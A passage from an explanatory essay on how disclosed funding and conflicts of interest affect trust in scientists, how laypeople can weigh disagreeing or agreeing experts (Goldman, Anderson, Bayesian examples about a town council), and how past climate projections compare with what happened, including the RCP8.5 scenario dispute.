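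Scientists who review papers for journals may not react at all. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes an experiment with real submissions in which some reviewers saw the authors' declarations and others did not. The declarations had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations or on their ratings of the methods, conclusions and objectivity, even when the authors had reported a conflict. Perhaps the reviewers felt they could judge the paper for themselves. But if some of the bias lies in trials that a company never submitted, even a careful reviewer can't see it in the manuscript.

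Readers can also miss a vested interest when nobody draws attention to it. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In some versions, the critic worked for a firm with something to lose, such as a producer of weight-loss pills. Psychology students gave slightly less weight to these critics, but two groups of other adults largely ignored the connection. All three groups noticed when the critic came from outside the relevant field. These readers had to spot the conflict in the critic's job description, whereas Barnes's participants read a whole sentence about it.

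### Advisers who admitted a conflict and exaggerated more

Telling people about a conflict of interest can also change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high, and they exaggerated the value. They exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the payment, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough.

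Suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest says it holds $20, and the listener believes it. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $25 instead. The listener sensibly takes off $3 and guesses $22, which is $4 too high rather than $2.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration: advisers start higher because they expect listeners to discount their figures, and they feel freer to push their own interest because they have been honest about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An online atlas of replications lists one repeat of the 2011 study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah's advisers, who were estimating house prices, again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. Listeners showed little or no sign of discounting the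 advice more, and across the two studies disclosure left listeners with less money.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest made advice less biased when advisers thought their profession put clients first, and more biased when they thought it put self-interest first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments where listeners can see that the adviser is lying, which is unrealistic because a doctor or geologist with a conflict usually believes their own advice.

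None of these advisers was a scientist publishing data that rivals could check, so the experiments are weak evidence that a funding declaration makes anyone exaggerate in a paper. They apply better to a consultant advising a council in person, where people may even follow advice they distrust. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that after a disclosure people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. A council can avoid some of this pressure by deciding after the consultant has left the room.

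### Distrust depends on whose money it is

Americans are much more suspicious of industry money than of government money. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are wary of industry-funded research* reports that 58 per cent of people surveyed in 2019 said they trusted findings less if an industry group had paid for them. When the federal government had paid, 28 per cent said they trusted findings less, 23 per cent said they trusted them more, and about half said it made no difference. Distrust of industry money rose with scientific knowledge, from 30 per cent of those who knew least to 80 per cent of those who knew most.

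Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, came closer to observing how people react than the survey, which recorded what people said they would do. They asked academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public how far they trusted a finding, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how this changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28 per cent. In one case, the author of a finding about supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness in a similar case. Trust fell by 36 per cent when people were told that a private company had paid the author, and by 21 per cent when they were told that the US Department of Justice had.

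Some difference is reasonable, but public bodies can also prefer a particular answer. Barrios and colleagues cite a study that found central bank researchers report larger benefits from their banks' bond-buying programmes than outside researchers do.

The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37 per cent, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44 per cent. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that readers suspect wishful thinking more than bribery. Readers may also treat a conflict of interest as something an author either has or doesn't have.

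Control over the research mattered much more. Trust fell by 52 per cent if a credit card company had supplied the data and could review the paper before publication, but rose by 12 per cent if the company had given up the right to review it. People can evidently respond to the details that matter, but declarations seldom include them.

The 28 per cent understates how much readers discount a conflicted paper, because they probably suspected some conflicts before anyone mentioned one. If r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers already expect to be conflicted, then

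discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r)).

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts of interest in 39 per cent of recent papers in a leading economics journal. If λ is set to that share, 0.39, and r to 0.28, the discount is also about 39 per cent. This assumes that readers suspect conflicts in the same share of papers, which nobody checked.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because respondents chose phrases and the researchers converted them to numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as 20 per cent less and "seriously" less as 50 per cent less. Asking people to rate a finding, mentioning a conflict and asking again also suggests to them that they should change their rating. In January 2026 the team added a second experiment to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of planned economics trials. The team planned to recruit 20,878 people and show each of them a single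 finding, with or without a conflict.

These studies provide less evidence about reactions to scientists who compete for public grants, because Pew asked about federal funding in general, not about a scientist's need for the next grant. Some evidence suggests that people do suspect scientists' motives. ANU Reporter (2024) describes an American study by Kimin Eom of the Australian National University, in which information about scientists' financial motives lowered trust in science. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 32 per cent of Americans thought that the best available science influenced climate research findings most of the time.

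### Does openness help people who can't judge what they are told?

In 2025 philosophers debated whether experts earn trust by being more open. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik began with Covid vaccines for children aged 12 to 15, which American health officials recommended and Britain's vaccine advisers did not. They argued that nobody has expert authority on public matters unless the public trusts them, so experts should admit their uncertainty, their disagreements and the value judgments in their advice.

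Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replied that expertise doesn't depend on who believes in it, and that openness often fails to produce trust. When somebody leaked climate scientists' emails in 2009, many readers mistook ordinary scientific practice for cheating. British shoppers judged the safety of a genetically modified food fairly sensibly, but their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government was satisfied with it. Dishonest people can also imitate humility and candour. Watson recommends that laypeople suspend judgment while experts disagree, and ask someone they trust in a neighbouring field.

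Asking a neighbouring expert is good advice, but a council with a cracked slope above the town can't suspend judgment for long. The shoppers' reactions are also better evidence of distrust in a messenger than of harm from disclosure.

Byron Hyde (2025) argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness about good news raises trust, but openness about bad news, such as a conflict of interest, lowers it. An institution that wanted only to be trusted would therefore do best to lie. Hyde rejects lying and would instead teach people not to expect scientists to be perfect. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* explains that some people think good scientists never have conflicts, so they take any declared conflict as an admission of wrongdoing.

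The council ought to trust the geologist's report somewhat less if a developer paid for it, so lost trust can show that disclosure has worked, although much of this dispute treats it as a failure. Disclosure also helps people who never read the declarations. Researchers could measure the funding effects in drug trials only because many trial reports listed their funders. Nobody can measure such effects where authors conceal their ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers on technology that acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests.

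A declaration is least useful when everyone could make it. Acem, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Why I declare a conflict of interest and you should not*, ask whether scientists should declare that they benefit from publishing. The same question applies to needing grants. If both geologists who disagree about a slope need grants, declaring it doesn't help the council choose between them.

### Imagining the funder on the other side

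Readers who discount a study because of who funded it can ask whether they would discount it as much if the same funder had backed the opposite conclusion. Suppose a conservation charity opposes new houses below a slope and pays for a study that finds the slope dangerous. A reader who also dislikes the houses might hardly discount the study. That reader could imagine that the charity had wanted the houses built and that its study, with the same methods and the same control over the data, had found the slope safe.

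The imaginary finding has to suit the funder as much as the real one did, because a finding that goes against the funder often deserves less distrust. The people Barrios and colleagues surveyed seemed to know this. When a study relied on a ride-hailing company's private data, their trust fell by 27 per cent if the result favoured the industry and by 13 per cent if it didn't.

Readers did worse when the conflict was political. One example was a study of whether access to abortion raises women's lifetime earnings. Trust fell by 32 per cent when the author was a Republican donor who found no effect, but by only 19 per cent when the author was a Democratic donor who found a benefit, although each result suited its author's party. The gap would be justified only if readers had reason to think that Republican economists skew their results more than Democratic ones do.

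Economists' trust also fell less when the author worked in their own field. When the supermarket study's author had earned $400,000 from a private company, specialists in competition between firms lowered their trust by 23 per cent and finance specialists by 39 per cent. When a share-trading study's author had taken $1 million in consulting fees, finance specialists lowered their trust by 15 per cent and competition specialists by 36 per cent. Barrios and colleagues conclude that people underestimate bias in their own field, but insiders may also be judging their colleagues correctly while outsiders are too harsh.

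If the discount changes when the conclusion does, the reader should look for a difference between the real and imaginary studies that justifies the change, such as who held the data or who could block publication. If there is none, both studies should get the same discount. The reader may still find one conclusion more plausible, but should account for that in the prior.

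## Choosing between experts who disagree, and counting those who agree

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to tear out a wooden playground. Two toxicologists disagree about whether the preservative in the timber can damage children's kidneys. The manufacturer paid for the research of the one who calls it safe, and a charity that campaigns to ban the preservative paid for the research of the one who calls it dangerous. (The preservative and the dispute are imaginary.)

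If the toxicologists are equally biased in opposite directions, their statements cancel out. Suppose the charity's toxicologist is as biased as the geologist who wanted a grant, and warns about 90 per cent of dangerous preservatives and 40 per cent of safe ones. A warning again has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the company's toxicologist reassures people about 40 per cent of dangerous preservatives and 90 per cent of safe ones, a reassurance has a ratio of 0.44. The two ratios multiply to 1, so a council that thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the preservative was dangerous should still think so, and needs some other way to decide which toxicologist to believe.

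### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople can rarely check a technical argument, but Goldman thought they could notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. In the playground dispute, the charity's toxicologist objects that the company tested dry adult skin, but children have wet hands and put them in their mouths. The company's toxicologist replies only that the test followed official guidelines. He or she then objects that the charity's rats received 500 times a child's dose, and the charity's toxicologist responds with a second experiment at a much lower dose. The council doesn't need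 to know any toxicology to see that only the charity's toxicologist has answered the other's objection.

Good debaters can exploit this test. Goldman accepted that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching, and Thomas Grundmann, in a later paper also called *Experts*, doubts that debating skill should carry substantial weight. He describes a German television debate from January 2019 about nitrogen oxides, the pollutants that prompted proposed bans on diesel cars. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side. He had argued that if small amounts were toxic, smokers, who inhale vastly more, would die within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but of the two, only Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides, and by Grundmann's account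 the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared Wichmann's view.

Agreement from other experts is easier to observe, and Grundmann considers it the best guide available. But laypeople need to know who the experts are before they can count them. Grundmann suggests that they start by trusting science to select competent people, and withdraw that trust if they learn that a field punishes dissent or tolerates fraud. Goldman worried about counting because a guru and a thousand obedient followers supply only one opinion. If eleven scientists sign a letter supporting the charity and four sign one supporting the company, the council learns little until it finds out how the signers formed their views.

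Appraisals by "meta-experts" include degrees, prizes and professional posts. They are easy to look up, but Goldman pointed out that the people who award them mostly certify that someone has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic claims. If the methods are poor, the credential is weak evidence of expertise. Credentials are also based on past work. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Both toxicologists in the playground dispute are professors, so their titles don't help us choose between them.

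Evidence about interests helps most when only one expert has something to gain. Goldman cited a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of company-sponsored ones. If both experts have a stake, the council has to compare how much control their funders had. For example, the manufacturer may have been able to block publication while the charity was not.

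Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. An expert who repeatedly passes such tests must know something that other people don't, and can then train and vouch for others. But damage from a preservative might take decades to appear, and the council has to decide this year.

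### Anderson's criteria for laypeople

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wrote criteria for readers with a high-school education and web access. The reader first ranks each speaker's expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. The reader then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picked statistics and misrepresentation of opponents. The reader also checks whether scientists answer to their colleagues. Bad signs include refusing to share data, going to the press before convincing other experts, and repeating refuted claims.

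Finally, the reader checks whether trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys of researchers and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent. Goldman, by contrast, looked for grounds to prefer one of two experts while they still disagreed.

Anderson's list leaves out successful predictions and puts more emphasis on conduct. Her test for repeated claims is also easier to apply than a judgment about who is winning a debate. Suppose someone says that no fossils show animals in transition between species, and a palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the first person just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that something is wrong. But the test catches only crude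 evasion. If the person instead replies that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply passes the test even though it is false.

The two lists also treat grants differently. Goldman treats funding only as a possible source of bias. Anderson treats money from a funder with a stake in the result as a reason to doubt a scientist's honesty, but she treats a record of winning major grants as evidence of expertise. A critic who dismissed everyone with a grant would therefore dismiss many of the people she ranks near the top for expertise.

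By Anderson's criteria, the two toxicologists are equally expert, and both have a conflict of interest. The company's toxicologist keeps repeating the point about official guidelines and won't release the raw data. The charity's toxicologist has released her data, but she announced the results in a newspaper before any journal had reviewed them. The council has a modest reason to trust the charity's toxicologist more. Since other experts haven't reached a consensus, Anderson would advise the council not to accept either conclusion yet.

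The council still has to do something, because children will keep using the playground in the meantime. It has at least learned from the arguments that much of the dispute is about how much preservative gets into children's bodies. A laboratory could investigate this by wiping children's hands after they play and measuring what comes off. If the council pays for the test and promises to publish the result, neither sponsor can suppress it.

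### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose that three scientists warn the council about the preservative, and that each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the scientists worked independently, Bayes' rule allows the council to multiply the ratios:

1/9 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 1.27.

Odds of 1.27 to 1 are a probability of 56 per cent. If two of the scientists only repeated what the third had said, only one ratio counts, and the council's belief rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

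Goldman proved the general rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint support is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

If Y always agrees with X, the second bracket is 1, and Y's support adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's support counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by doing a separate experiment, or by thinking of objections that X had missed and finding that they fail.

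The council will seldom know whether the three scientists worked independently. This table assumes there is some chance that all three relied on one source, and that otherwise they worked separately.

| Chance that the scientists share one source | Belief after three warnings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that three scientists share a source noticeably weakens their warnings as evidence. If the preservative is safe, three independent scientists will all warn about it only 6 per cent of the time, but three who rely on one source will do so 40 per cent of the time. A small chance of copying can therefore account for a large part of the risk that all three are wrong.

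Scientists under the same pressure can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Goldman worried that researchers might habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to improve their field's chances of funding. The council earlier allowed a one-in-three chance that the geologist would warn whatever the facts. Suppose it allows the same chance that everyone who studies preservatives would do so, and that otherwise they are all neutral. The first warning again raises the council's belief to 21 per cent, and two more warnings leave it unchanged.

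Ten unanimous warnings would lower it to 16 per cent, because ten neutral scientists who each miss one danger in ten would all notice a real danger only about 35 per cent of the time. Complete agreement therefore begins to suggest that the scientists would have warned whether or not the danger was real.

Agreement among scientists with grants is still evidence of a hazard. If the need for money makes each scientist somewhat readier to warn, the 40 per cent rate of false warnings already includes that effect, and three warnings from separate investigations still raise the council's belief to 56 per cent. Their agreement stops being evidence only if the need for money is strong enough to make scientists give the same answer regardless of what they find.

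### Signs that experts reached their views separately

Agreement between experts counts for more when they have different funders, especially funders who wanted different answers. If scientists working for the manufacturer and the charity both found that children absorb very little preservative, the council could be fairly confident in that finding. Agreement between scientists working for two charities in the same campaign would add much less confidence.

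When studies that agree used different methods, it is less likely that one mistake explains every result. An experiment on rats and a study of carpenters' medical records might both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. Different data also help, because ten papers that analyse the same blood samples will all be wrong if the samples were contaminated. Agreement between countries helps if their governments and industries want different things, but national regulators sometimes review the same file of company studies.

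Agreement in a field is also more reassuring if some dissenters have kept their jobs. The dissenters may be wrong, but they show that other scientists could have disagreed without losing their jobs, so those who agreed probably had better reasons than fear. Grundmann gives the opposite example of Soviet biology, where geneticists who disagreed with the official doctrine, Lysenkoism, lost their jobs.

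The council can use these signs to recount the signatures. Suppose nine of the charity's eleven supporters had only read its rat study, while the other two had worked together on the carpenters' records. The company's four scientific supporters had each done a separate absorption test. Counting investigations instead of people changes the count from eleven against four to two against four. But if all four tests used dry adult skin, they could all have the same error, and the company may have little more than one good piece of evidence. The nine readers' opinions might deserve some weight if they had checked the rat study critically.

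A long list of signatories can include few experts. Anderson describes a petition against the mainstream view of global warming with a claimed 31,072 signatories in 2008. Only about 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. Scientific American sampled 30 of that group at random and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

### Can laypeople use these tests?

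In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Neil Levy accepts that Goldman and Anderson chose sensible criteria, but argues that laypeople can't use them to settle a lasting dispute. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert judges a question in someone else's field. Levy thinks that a layperson who judges whether a field's members are independent, or whether money has corrupted them, makes the same mistake with even less training.

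Experts' independence can be hard for an outsider to judge because scientists have to rely on each other. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and some papers have hundreds of authors who couldn't repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, so an outsider may not be able to tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

Levy says the same about money, which each side of the climate dispute accuses the other of protecting. Anyone who disproved the consensus would be famous, but Levy points out that this would probably take many laboratories years of work, which the same pressures would make hard to fund. He doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks an undecided layperson can't measure the difference.

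Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. They believe a professor because they trust the university, and believe that a funder is corrupt because they read it in a newspaper they trust. Someone who starts out trusting bad sources can check credentials and funding just as carefully and still believe the wrong expert. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for example by making reliable news sources and real experts easier to recognise.

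This is a serious objection to Anderson's claim that her criteria are easy to apply, particularly where a rich sponsor can pay for convincing imitations of expertise. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to adjust a probability. The council can find out that nine people read the same study, or that a company could block publication, without being able to judge toxicology well, though it does need help to decide whether a test on dry skin is misleading. If it can't tell whether experts are independent, it can treat that as uncertainty and use a lower row of the table.

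Moti Mizrahi doubts that an expert's opinion is evidence at all. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* lists studies in which judges, doctors, estate agents and philosophers showed many of the same biases as novices. A systematic search found 17 relevant studies of bias in experts and novices, and none showed that experts were immune. Mizrahi had argued earlier that experts often do no better than novices at tasks such as forecasting and diagnosis.

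These findings are a good reason to be wary of an expert's hunch, but they don't support such a sweeping conclusion. Several of the 17 studies were of people in sport, such as goalkeepers and gymnastics judges. Another found that clinicians were less prone than students to look for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and Mizrahi found a similar result in a study outside the search. A biased expert can also still provide useful information.

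Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time. One expert who answered yes-or-no questions with that accuracy would raise someone's confidence in a claim from 10 per cent to only 12 per cent, but ten who independently agreed would raise it to 45 per cent. Mizrahi's argument applies only to opinions given without evidence. He accepts evidence from sound experimental procedures, so the council has reason to ask both toxicologists for their data.

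### Deferring to experts or judging their arguments

In 2018, Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated how far people should defer to experts. They spoke at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Lewis, a former doctor, said that people should move their beliefs toward an idealised expert consensus and give almost no weight to their own impressions. He asked the audience to imagine a stranger who had googled for two hours and decided that Iraq had no chemical weapons. Few people would change their minds much because of the stranger, he argued, so they shouldn't change them much after googling for two hours themselves.

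Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought that it often goes wrong in practice. People first have to decide who the experts are, and different groups can give different answers, as when most theologians believe in God and most philosophers don't. An error can also spread through a whole group if everybody defers to everybody else, as in a financial panic. Habryka preferred to find out how people had reached their conclusions, and would sometimes trust a friend whose reasoning he knew over a professor whose reasoning he couldn't see. He argued that general skills, such as making rough numerical estimates, can matter more than knowledge of a subject, and pointed to amateur forecasters who had outperformed specialists.

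Lewis replied that people tend to overrate their friends. He admitted that people can easily choose experts who give the answer they want, but still thought deferring to experts was usually safer than forming an independent view.

They came closer to agreeing about the difference between learning about a subject and making a decision. A mathematics student should argue against a strange theorem to understand it, even though the textbook is almost certainly right. Lewis was happy for people to develop their own theories as long as they would follow the balance of opinion if they suddenly had to give an answer.

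Lewis's argument about the stranger works well for impressions but less well for facts that other people can check. If a councillor spends two hours reading the company's study and notices that it tested only dry skin, anyone can open the study and confirm this without weighing the councillor's opinion against a toxicologist's. The councillor should defer more to toxicologists on whether wet skin absorbs enough of the preservative to harm a kidney, because that takes training to judge.

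An audience member asked what to do about experts in fields with bad incentives, such as medicine and academia. Lewis said that people who dismiss experts as biased should ask why they or their friends would be less biased. An expert's bias may not outweigh 20 years of study, and even a drug company finds it easier to sell a drug that works.

Habryka suggested working out how the experts reach their answers, and which questions they have an incentive to answer well, before asking how biased they are. The manufacturer needs to know whether its preservative will pass the official test, so its toxicologist is probably reliable about that. Nobody at the company has the same incentive to find out what happens when a four-year-old climbs on the timber with wet hands and then eats a sandwich.

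## Checking past warnings against what happened

The toxicologists in the playground dispute had made no earlier forecasts for the council to check, but many scientists have. The most direct way to find out whether a field exaggerates is to collect its dated forecasts and compare them with what happened. This requires no guesses about motives, although a field that exaggerates may do so for reasons unrelated to money.

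### How to score a forecast

In early 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that helps destroy ozone, high above the Arctic. That February the agency warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open there in the spring. None did, and the Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, as Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) recall in *Climate change prediction*.

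To judge this warning fairly, we need its exact wording and the conditions it depended on. NASA said only that an ozone hole could develop. The reactions also depended on a very cold stratosphere, where clouds that speed them up can form. Late winter that year was warmer than expected, so the clouds did not form. In the long, cold winter of 2010–11, a hole opened over the Arctic that was comparable to the Antarctic hole in some years.

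So the scientists were wrong about the weather, which was an input to their prediction, but right about the chemistry. Although a family that cancelled a trip to Norway in 1992 would care only that there was no hole, the chemistry matters more for deciding whether to believe the same chemists next time.

This distinction can become an excuse, because a forecaster can always blame the conditions afterwards. Blaming them is fair only if the forecaster stated the conditions in advance, or if someone can put the real conditions into the original method and check whether it gives the right answer.

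The choice of forecasts matters as much as the scoring. A reviewer can make any field look alarmist by listing only its false alarms, or complacent by listing only the hazards it missed. Famous failures are a particularly bad sample because people remember them for being wrong. It is better to set a rule before looking at the results, such as including every projection of a certain kind published between two dates, and then count the errors in both directions.

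### Projections of global warming since 1970

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) came close to this method in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for early papers that projected both future temperatures and the causes of the change, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They compared the resulting 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with measured temperatures up to 2017 or the end of each projection.

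The main input is radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. Climate modellers can't be expected to predict how much coal people will burn. To test the physics separately, the team calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

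The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would cause while the gas was still building up. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 watts of extra forcing, but the world warmed by 0.2°C per decade from 0.4 watts. The forecast was 50 per cent too warm, but both sets of numbers give an implied warming of 1.85°C, so the error came from the guess about emissions and not from the physics.

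| Test of the 17 projections | Too much warming | Consistent with measurements | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over time | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Temperature for a given forcing | 2 | 14 | 1 |

Critics often cite the projections that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988 and presented to Congress. The scenario he called perhaps the most plausible of his three overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Part of that error came from the scenario's forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming), which grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. This was largely because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After adjusting for the difference in forcing, the model still warmed about 21 per cent too much (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

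The same calculation can show when a forecast was right by luck. Several models from the 1970s predicted temperatures about right because two errors cancelled out. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which probably made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. Their test was fairly lenient, because a projection passed if its difference from the measurements could plausibly be zero, and passing is easier over a short, noisy period. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three are Hansen's scenarios from one model. Gavin Schmidt, the modeller who defended grant panels, was on the team and directs the NASA institute where Hansen made his projections. But the team published its data and code,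 so a sceptic can repeat the work.

### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists are biased towards caution, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their evidence came mainly from earlier comparisons of IPCC reports with measurements.

| Quantity | What scientists had projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
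| Temperature since 1990 | A range, in the 2001 report | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Summer sea ice in the Arctic | A slower decline | A record low in 2007, below the worst case in the models |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | A range of scenarios from 1999 | Close to the highest scenarios, until the financial crisis |
| Temperature and sea level, 1990 report | Central projections | Temperature rose less than projected, and sea level less than the median |

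The last row is an overestimate, which Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the IPCC's cautious claims about stronger hurricanes were close to those of a later expert group.

Their explanation is that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Critics outside science add to this caution. After the ozone episode, a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that scientists' best guesses for some climate outcomes had been worse than the figures in the reports.

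The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level may be an example. New observations showed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing faster than scientists could explain with their models. The IPCC could not agree on how to predict these changes, so it assumed the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Several scientists soon published higher estimates, some as high as two metres. IPCC scientists explained what they had left out and defended their choice as the best available at the time. Nobody can check that projection against the actual rise until much later this century.

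The case for understatement is stronger for sea level and ice than for climate projections in general. Brysse and colleagues relied on comparisons that other people had chosen to make, and two of the main ones used much of the same data, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. They also counted emissions near the top of the range as an underestimate, but emissions growth later flattened, and the error was in an input to the projections rather than in the climate science. Hausfather and colleagues, in a larger check, found no consistent bias in temperature projections.

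A Princeton programme funded by the oil company BP supported one member of the team, and the National Science Foundation later funded all four. BP had no obvious reason to want the team to conclude that climate scientists understate the danger. The team may have had some reason to want that conclusion, since it was responding to people who say climate scientists exaggerate the danger to get money, but the sea-level measurements don't depend on what the team wanted.

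### The very high emissions scenario

The critics have a stronger case about RCP8.5, a scenario that researchers published in 2011 as the highest of four standard pathways for climate models. The name refers to a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises about fivefold.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put the RCP8.5 scenario at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy. It was meant as a worst case, but many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely future if governments did nothing. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, blame the IPCC for that label. They counted more than 8,500 papers on Google Scholar that used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, over about 18 months.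 They called the misuse of scenarios one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity so far this century.

A paper that projects a 20 per cent fall in wheat yields under RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, may be correct. But if its press release says that yields will fall by 20 per cent unless governments act, readers will mistake a worst case for a forecast. The headline that put Japan's 80 per cent earthquake probability beside a worst-case death toll was misleading in a similar way.

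Pielke and Ritchie, who are among the harshest critics of RCP8.5, give technical reasons for its selection. Modellers wanted to compare their results with those in earlier reports, and a very strong forcing made the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explains that modellers mainly needed a low, a middle and a high pathway. None of these reasons concerns funding, although President Trump claimed in May 2026 that Democrats had used climate alarm to put billions into "bogus research programs" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, in *Factcheck*). Researchers who later studied crops or floods may have preferred RCP8.5 because large changes make more striking papers. That incentive is plausible, but the count of papers doesn't show whether it influenced them.

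Some scientists defended the scenario on its merits. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that the scenario's total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total, and that it best matched current and stated policies up to mid-century. The match with past emissions is weak support for the scenario's assumptions about the 2080s, because much of the difference between the pathways comes after the period compared. In the past decade, emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway, than to RCP8.5.

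Others said that a worst case is useful even if it is unlikely, because some dangers appear only at high temperatures. Warming could also release more greenhouse gas from soils and permafrost than the models assumed. A reply to Pielke and Ritchie, in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* in Issues in Science and Technology, called their charge about scientific integrity "wildly off base" and said researchers should explore a range of possible futures. That is a good reason to run the scenario, but it doesn't justify calling it business as usual.

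In April 2026 the researchers who design the standard scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also called plausibility a subjective judgment. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The highest new scenario has about half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5 and gives 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

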